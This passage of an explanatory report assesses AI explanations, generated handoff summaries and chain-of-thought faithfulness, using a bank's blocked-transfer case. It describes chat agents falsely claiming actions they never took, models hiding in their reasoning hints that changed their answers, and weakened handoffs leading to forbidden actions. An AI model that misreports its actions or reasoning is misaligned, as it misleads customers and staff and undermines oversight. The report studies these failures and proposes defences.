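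Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated how much revenue the retailer lost to wrong decisions, because a missed fraud does more damage than a wrongful refusal. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment's value. They set the cost of a wrongful refusal at 0.8 times its value, assuming a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing future business worth three times the payment. The analysts lost 8.9 per cent of the possible revenue with the score alone and between 9.7 and 11.6 per cent with the real explanations, but the difference could be due to chance.

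They also caught less of the fraud with the explanations, 38 to 41 per cent compared with 49 per cent without them. Each display contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught a similar share, 39 per cent, with the random lists, so they may have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. They said they were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP and 36 per cent with LIME. This confidence didn't make them more accurate or lead them to pass fewer payments to senior colleagues.

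The different shares of fraud do not alone explain why the two studies disagree. With 15 per cent fraud, the error rates from the first study would still give about 72 per cent accuracy with the score alone and 79 per cent with SHAP. The second study is the better guide because it included more decisions and used the placebos. But both studies relied on the same three people, who went through the stages in a fixed order and may have learned to ignore the lists.

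### Moderators who worked faster

Explanations saved time in a content moderation study. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words marked and labelled, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

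The marked words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post out of about 18, or 7.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 2.0 seconds). The policy rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

Calabrese and colleagues also planted mistakes. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke one but came with a wrong explanation. The explanations did not make moderators significantly less accurate on these posts, probably because moderators could read the whole post and check whether the label fitted the words. The saving is an estimate of what good explanations could achieve, since the correct ones came from human annotations. Calabrese and colleagues chose not to generate them with software because the best published model made too many errors.

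### Students and doctors

A list of reasons can change what people think about without making them right more often. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) asked 102 students to judge a model's predictions that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP contributions as well. They were right 59 per cent of the time without SHAP and 61 per cent with it. The data ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

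In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about pupils' maths results. SHAP drew their attention to facts they would otherwise have overlooked. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people who saw the SHAP contributions mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't. Accuracy still did not improve significantly, and the data on time were inconclusive.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test, in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Half of the cases with AI advice used a standard model, and the other half used a model deliberately biased to make systematic errors. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

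| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0 per cent without AI. With the biased model, the explanations reduced the loss in accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have prevented more than half of the loss or slightly increased it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour suggests that the result was weak because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

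The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study with a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a highlighted image. The 0.8-point gain from adding the image was not statistically significant.

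### Explanations written by language models

Language models can give reasons in full sentences, which people like. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants rated written explanations of why a review might be fake much higher than highlighted words, especially for satisfaction and clarity. Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions, as the fraud analysts' misplaced confidence shows.

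*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one of the largest gains in accuracy. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right on 60 per cent of them.

| Help shown | Agreed when the model was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
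| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Persuasion alone can't explain this, because people who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the correct predictions and rejected more of the wrong ones. But when the model was wrong, they still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly. The study also seems to have been small, since its test statistics imply about 80 or 90 participants.

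The evidence from radiology is harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

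Some of that advantage may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one extra case in 20 could add up to 5 points. Spitzer and colleagues also compared the formats using only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all of them or wrong in all of them. Radiologists were right on 94.0 per cent of these with the reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. However, this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made a larger difference, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes.

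Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice give little support to their belief that the reasoning helped radiologists to find errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the standard output, although the two sets of cases were not identical. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time.

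The study most relevant to deferral separates the evidence from the model's reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a Google DeepMind system that searches the web to check whether a sentence is true. It was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 it was least confident about, it was right on 60.5 per cent, while the majority vote of people recruited online was right on 71.3 per cent. Leaving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

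Jain and colleagues then gave people different amounts of help with the uncertain sentences. When the display included the model's reasoning, label and confidence, people relied on the model too much. When it included only search results and quoted evidence, people did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent, which implies people were right on about 85 per cent of the uncertain sentences. For the blocked transfer, these results favour showing the worker both names and leaving out the paragraph about why a mismatch is suspicious.

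### When an explanation can help

Three conditions account for many of these results. An explanation is most likely to correct a wrong verdict if:

1. The worker can check it against the file.
2. It points to something relevant that the worker would have missed.
3. It looks different when the verdict is wrong.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 verdicts wrong, and its explanation looks odd for 15 of those and for 8 of the 80 right ones. A verdict with an odd explanation then has a 65 per cent chance of being wrong (15 of 23). If the explanation looked odd for 5 of the wrong verdicts and 20 of the right ones, the chance would be 20 per cent, the same as before anyone read the explanation.

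The LSAT questions and the quoted web evidence meet the first condition well, because people could check what they were told against a text in front of them. The marked words in the Snapchat posts meet it too, but experienced moderators probably miss little in a short post, which would explain why the marks saved time without preventing errors.

The fraud analysts could also check the listed inputs, and some did. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the lists would have given them little new information. The analysts noticed that the placebos were poor and rated the information much lower. But they had no reason to decide differently, because a random list under a score is no evidence of whether the score is right. In the experiments by Weerts and colleagues, people noticed overlooked facts but did no better, so the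 second condition requires those facts to be relevant.

People also miss some faults in an explanation more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning with planted errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and they rarely noticed missing steps.

The three conditions do not explain every result. Radiologists could compare the step-by-step reasoning with the scan, yet they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Such conditions are also easy to fit to results that are already known, and none of these experiments varied all three separately.

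### The defenders' reply

Defenders of explanations can object that many of these studies tested the wrong people, on artificial tasks, with unsuitable explanations. The objection about people is the weakest. Several studies used students and online volunteers, but fraud analysts, moderators and neurosurgeons did not become significantly more accurate with explanations either, and the volunteers who checked facts with quoted evidence did improve significantly. Experts may even gain less from explanations, in which case a bank's new staff would benefit more than its experienced analysts.

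The complaint about artificial tasks is stronger, although the fraud study's results became less favourable to explanations when its designers made it more realistic. Even the second version differed from real work. The analysts got no feedback on their mistakes, so they could not learn when to trust a list. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal reviewing. Some seem to have checked the listed values more carefully than they would at work, which may be partly why the explanations slowed them down.

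The best defence of explanations is that the ones that failed were unsuitable. Most of the failures involved lists of each input's contribution or highlighted images, which designers can generate for almost any model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts saw either highlighted inputs or similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. The fraud analysts asked for related information on how the highlighted inputs compared with their team's past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been.

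For the blocked transfer, the bank could show the worker two similar payments and their outcomes. If both were legitimate payments to tradespeople, the worker would have a reason to doubt the 0.81. This kind of explanation could meet the third condition because the examples may look different when the model is wrong.

None of these experiments measured whether explanations help staff to answer the person affected, such as a customer whose loan the system refused.

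### A trial on real escalations

A bank could test the defenders' reply on its own deferred payments. Every worker would see the handoff record and the verdict, so that only the explanation varied. For each payment, the software would randomly choose one of four displays:

1. No explanation.
2. A list of contributions.
3. Similar past payments and their outcomes.
4. A written account of why the model was uncertain.

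The last display follows *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which compares explanations of a model's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict. Choosing the display separately for each payment would avoid the fixed order used in the fraud studies. The bank could include random reasons as placebos in tests on closed cases, but it should not give them to staff while a customer is waiting for money.

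The bank would record the total time per case, including phone calls and any later complaint. It would also record how often staff accepted right verdicts and how often they accepted wrong ones. To find out which verdicts were right, senior investigators would need to examine every case afterwards without seeing the display or the first decision. Some cases would stay unresolved, and the bank should report how many in each group. For the written accounts, the bank could borrow a measure from *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which plants errors in a model's reasoning and asks participants to identify the faulty step.

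Suppose staff correct half of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, and a useful explanation would raise this to 60 per cent. The trial would need about 390 wrong verdicts per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a third of deferred verdicts are wrong, it would need about 4,700 payments across all displays. Five analysts spending six minutes on each payment could decide them in 12 working days, but one senior investigator spending half an hour on each would need more than a year.

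If an explanation only saved time, the bank could still use it, as long as staff did not accept more wrong verdicts. If it made staff equally more likely to accept right and wrong verdicts, the bank should leave it out of deferred cases, where persuading staff gains little and can do harm. The trial should run for several months, because Jain and colleagues found that even the evidence-only display stopped helping once people had practised, and the displays that steered people more began to do harm.

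## Is the account handed over true?

A record or an explanation helps the receiving worker only if it is true. Besides the action log, the worker may receive a *generated summary*, an account of the case written by a language model. A model may also generate an explanation of its own verdict or reply. This explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what produced that verdict or reply. Each of these sources has its own typical errors.

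| Source | Typical error | How it could look in the blocked transfer | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Missing entry | The agent looked up the payment, but the log has no lookup | The payment database's own records |
| Generated summary | Omission | No mention of the unanswered scam questions | Reading the log as well |
| Generated summary | Invention | "The customer confirmed the payee by phone", though nobody called | Searching the log for a call |
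| Stated reasons | Unfaithful reason | The agent gives the bank's usual release time as the reason for its promise, but the customer's impatience prompted it | Rerunning the chat with a patient customer |

### Gaps in the log

A log entry is usually the most trustworthy account of an action, because the software that acts also writes the entry. But developers decide which events to log, and a lookup they forgot to include will be missing. A program can also crash after it acts but before it writes the entry, and a colleague's phone call may never be logged. A log can also record an action that never took effect, for example when software writes "transfer blocked" as it sends the instruction and the payment system then rejects the instruction. Separate entries for the instruction and the confirmation would prevent this.

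A missing log entry can mean that nothing happened or that the software didn't record it. In the blocked transfer, the log shows no lookup before 11:24, so the worker concludes that the agent's promise had no basis. The worker could not conclude this if the software never logged lookups. A bank can measure some gaps by comparing the log with an independent record. If the payment system recorded 1,000 blocks in a month and the log contains only 990 of them, the log is missing 1% of blocks. The bank can't check lookups this way unless the database keeps its own record of who read what.

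### Requirements that turn into suggestions

A summary can keep a fact and still lose what the fact requires. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks, such as sharing a document outside the company when the necessary security approval is missing. Each run had three stages:

1. A language model read the whole case and identified the unmet condition.
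2. A model wrote a handoff under one of several sets of instructions.
3. A model that saw the handoff, but not the full policy, chose an action from a fixed list.

In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality and no reason to miss the deadline. The next model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the first model had identified the condition correctly. The table shows how often the handoff then weakened or lost the condition, and how often the next model chose a forbidden action.

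| How the handoff treated the condition | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the account but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
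| Shortened the account over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Across all these conditions, the share of requirements that were weakened or lost also varied widely by model configuration, from 16 per cent for one of the six to 70 per cent for another.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding a stop label, the unmet condition, the person responsible for resolving it and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the unmet condition reduced forbidden actions only slightly, from 81.2 to 73.4 per cent, while adding only the stop label reduced them to zero. This suggests that "Scam questions: no answers" may be too weak an entry for the blocked transfer. "Do not release until the customer has answered the scam questions" would be safer, if that is the bank's rule.

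The size of this effect partly reflects the design, because the instructions told the last model to obey explicit stops and proceed despite mere caveats. The recipients were all models, the tasks were synthetic, and several sets of instructions deliberately pushed towards weakening or losing the condition. A bank worker might be suspicious of an approval that someone calls a formality, or might be glad of an excuse to close the case. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a bank's summaries would mislead its staff. Even without such pressure, though, a light summary weakened or lost the condition in 12 of 48 runs in a smaller comparison, and an ordinary handoff did so in all 48.

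### What doctors found in generated summaries

Tests with human readers come mostly from hospitals. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, built a system that writes handoff notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. It used fixed rules to copy test results, vital signs, medications and similar data from the record, and a version of the 2023 language model Llama 2 to write the patient's history, possible diagnoses and care plan. Three emergency physicians rated the system's notes and the notes physicians had originally written for 50 patients.

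The physicians' notes scored higher on every measure. Out of five, they averaged 4.36 for usefulness and 4.50 for patient safety, compared with 4.04 and 4.06 for the system's notes. The error rate was 9.6 per cent for the system's notes and 2.0 per cent for the physicians'. The raters considered none of the faults life-threatening, but they placed the system's omissions at the next most serious level in 13 of their 150 ratings, and its faulty logic at that level in 11. They found only five invented statements and judged that all of them carried little or no risk.

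Automatic scoring gave the opposite result. On a measure of how well a note agrees with its source documents, the system scored 0.691 and the physicians 0.456. Hartman and colleagues explain that such measures give higher scores for detail and similar wording, whereas physicians write briefly, use jargon and add knowledge from outside the notes. A bank that checked its AI system's summaries only with such software could conclude that they were better than its staff's.

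The study's lead author worked for the company Abstractive Health, and the three raters had designed the system's rules and helped prepare its training data. These ties would tend to favour the system, so its lower scores are more convincing. But Llama 2 is an old model that could take in only a few pages at a time, and newer models may leave out less.

Omissions remain the main problem in newer tests. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians who used generated summaries of patients' records. Most comments were positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. In one case of invention, a summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" instead of "moderate". *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written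 discharge summaries* describes a Dutch hospital's test of unedited summaries, in which 6.8 per cent received low scores for completeness because of omissions.

These figures may understate the problem because nothing in a summary shows that something was left out. A reader can check a suspicious sentence against the file, but physicians who comment on summaries during their work will notice an omission only if they already know the patient or read the full record.

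*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of tools that write up consultations, found that the tools most often left out patients' personal circumstances, their reported symptoms and normal findings. In a bank, the equivalent of a normal finding is a passed check. If the summary leaves out that the customer passed the identity check, the worker will probably ask them to prove their identity again.

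In hospitals, a doctor who has treated the patient can notice what an AI-written draft lacks. Hartman and colleagues intended a clinician to correct each draft before it went to the ward, and in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, physicians used drafts to write their discharge notes. But when a chat agent passes on a customer, no member of staff has seen the case before, so nobody can correct the summary for the receiving worker, who can only compare it with the record.

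### Small omissions add up

A worker often needs all the facts, so a summary that keeps each one 95 per cent of the time may be less reliable than it sounds. The blocked transfer has about eight conditions that matter: the scam questions are unanswered, nobody has called the customer, the name check failed, the promise runs out at 13:24, the agent made that promise without a lookup, the bank must justify the hold and notify the customer by the end of Wednesday, the hold ends on Monday, and released money may be unrecoverable.

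If a summary drops each of n conditions independently with probability p, the probability that it loses at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight conditions and p at 5 per cent, this is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that the case passes through three summaries, each written only from the one before.

| Chance of dropping each condition | At least one of eight lost after one summary | At least one lost after three |
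|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 10% | 57% | 92% |

To keep incomplete summaries below 5 per cent after one handoff, the model could drop each condition no more than about once in 150 times.

Real omissions are probably not independent. With an average loss of 0.4 conditions per summary, 5 per cent of summaries are incomplete if a few poor ones lose every condition and the rest lose none, but 40 per cent are incomplete if no summary loses more than one. A bank therefore cannot tell how many of its customers are affected from the average omission rate alone.

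Some conditions also matter more than others. Losing the Monday deadline may do no harm if the worker settles the case on Tuesday, but losing the scam questions could cost the customer £1,800.

### Claims of actions that never happened

A chat agent might write "I've asked the payments team to look at this" without having contacted anyone. Language models generate text that fits the conversation, and this sentence fits many customer-service conversations. The model can produce it whether or not the software has sent a message, unless the designers link the sentence to the actual sending.

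A false claim of this kind can do more damage than an ordinary factual mistake. The customer stops following up with the bank because they think someone there is already dealing with the payment. The receiving worker may wait for the payments team for the same reason. If a language model writes the handoff summary from the transcript, it can record "Payments team notified" as if that were an established fact.

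The hospital trials do not show how often agents make false claims about their own actions, because they counted invented facts about patients. Sun and colleagues recorded which action a model chose, but not whether models reported their actions truthfully afterwards.

A bank could measure its own agent's rate of false claims by using software to find each sentence in which the agent claims to have taken an action and check for a matching log entry. Suppose the software finds 10,000 claims in a month and 50 have no match. Staff investigate those 50 and find that 20 of the actions happened but were not logged, while the other 30 claims were false, a rate of 0.3 per cent. The bank would also need to check a sample of the matched claims, because the software might match a claim about messaging the payments team to a message about another customer.

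### Testing a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a *chain of thought*. If this text were a faithful account, a worker could read it to find out why the agent made its promise. Researchers cannot simply look inside the model and compare, so they test faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
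2. They ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that probably changed the answer.

Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. These models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

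The rate varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a hint claiming they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent of the time. The lower rate is a concern for a bank's chat agent, which may well see its own earlier replies to the customer.

These percentages depend on the method as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. A supplier's claim that its model's reasons are "80 per cent faithful" therefore means little without a description of the test.

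Staff may also see only the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, a bank that passes on the answer without the reasoning leaves out most of these acknowledgments.

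The most relevant findings for escalation concern information that a model gets from other software. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their political views, and checked whether the answer followed them. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in data returned by a tool. Let f be the share of answers that follow the preference, and m the share of those in which the reasoning states the decision to do so. The share of all answers with an unacknowledged influence is then:

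f × (1 − m)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states this in 80 per cent of them, the influence is unacknowledged in 10 per cent of all answers. If the reasoning states it in only 50 per cent of them, that share rises to 25 per cent. In the experiment, when the evidence came from a tool, all 15 models stated the influence in a smaller proportion of the answers that followed the preference. The share of all answers with an unacknowledged influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher.

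A bank's agent gets most of its facts from tools. If a customer's file contained the note "important client, avoid delays", the note could prompt the agent to promise a quick release without appearing in its reasoning. The experiment used questions of opinion and a tool call the researchers had written in advance, so the figures may not hold for payments. But the effect went in the same direction for every model, and that is a good reason not to treat the reasoning as a list of everything that influenced a reply.

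Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues tried this, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unacknowledged influence from user messages increased.

Models also give unfaithful reasons without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such reasons in responses to ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same answer to two opposite questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

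Anthropic's recent reports still show unfaithful reasoning, although less in its more powerful models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. A hint test detects only one kind of failure, in which the model justifies an answer it reached in another way. Researchers also need to alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it, and reword it to see whether the exact words carry hidden information. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests.

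A worker can still use a stated reason to decide what to check. If the agent writes that the payment looked routine, the worker can open the payment record and see the block. But the handoff record should label the statement as the agent's explanation and keep it separate from the logged actions.

### Fields, links and audits

No single remedy covers all these errors.

| Remedy | Omitted condition | Weakened requirement | Invented fact or action | Unfaithful reason |
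|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields filled from the log | Prevents it in the chosen fields | Prevents it if the field states what staff must not do | Prevents it in the chosen fields | No effect |
| Sentences linked to log entries | Little effect | Little effect | Exposes it if the worker opens the link | No effect |
| Audits for omissions | Measure it | Measure it | Measure it only if auditors also check each sentence | No effect |

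Filling fields from the log is the strongest of these methods. The language model no longer writes the essential facts, but it can still summarise the rest of the conversation. Hartman and colleagues used this division for test results and medications. However, any fact missing from the log will also be missing from those fields, and each field needs a rule for filling it. There is no such rule for a promise made in a free-form chat unless the agent has to make its promises through the payment system.

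In a linked summary, each sentence carries the number of a log entry meant to support it, and the worker can click to see the entry. Software can reject a sentence that has no number or cites an entry that doesn't exist, which would stop "Payments team notified" if nobody had sent a message. But an entry can exist without supporting the sentence. "Approval is a formality" could link to a real entry about the missing approval, and only a worker who read the entry would notice the mismatch. A summary can also omit the scam questions even if every sentence in it has a valid link.

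To find omissions, an auditor has to start from the record and check the summary against it. Someone who hasn't read the summary goes through the full log and transcript of a randomly chosen case and lists what the next worker would need. A colleague then marks each item as kept, weakened or missing in the summary. The bank should report how many summaries have at least one serious loss, as well as the average loss per item.

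Models could do some of this work at lower cost, but people would have to check them. Sun and colleagues had five models judge 240 handoffs. The models' majority verdict matched the study's own scoring 93 per cent of the time on whether the condition still restricted action, but only 65 per cent of the time on whether the handoff named the person responsible.

Audits come too late for the customers in the sample. For an action that is hard to undo, the bank can also set the payment system to block the £1,800 until the scam questions are answered or a supervisor agrees. Sun and colleagues tested a milder version, an instruction to check for authorisation. It reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, but the handoffs stayed as damaged as before. Blocking the payment protects the money but not the rest of the case, because the worker still wouldn't know about the promise.

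### When a summary alone would be enough

A bank could reasonably let staff work from summaries alone if it showed that they decide as well without the record as with it. High ratings from readers are not enough, because readers can miss omissions, and a good score from automatic comparison is even weaker evidence.

A suitable trial would use closed cases with known outcomes and randomly give staff either the summary alone or the summary with the record. The bank would compare wrong releases, wrongly continued holds, missed promises and repeated checks. Suppose staff with the record decide 5 per cent of cases wrongly, and the bank will accept an error rate at most one percentage point higher without the record. If the summary alone works just as well, the bank would need about 5,900 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it meets this limit. Five analysts, each taking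 six minutes per case, could finish in about 30 working days.

Rare but serious omissions need a separate audit, because a trial of this size could easily miss them. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen cases that had an unfinished fraud check and find that every summary mentions it, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the true omission rate is below about 1 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on the payments. Auditors who compare generated summaries with ones written by staff should not know which is which. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, where emergency physicians compared pairs of summaries for 99 visits.

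The bank could start with routine questions, where a missing detail means the customer has to send a second message, and continue to show staff the record for payments they cannot reverse. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model, because a low omission rate for one model is weak evidence about the next.
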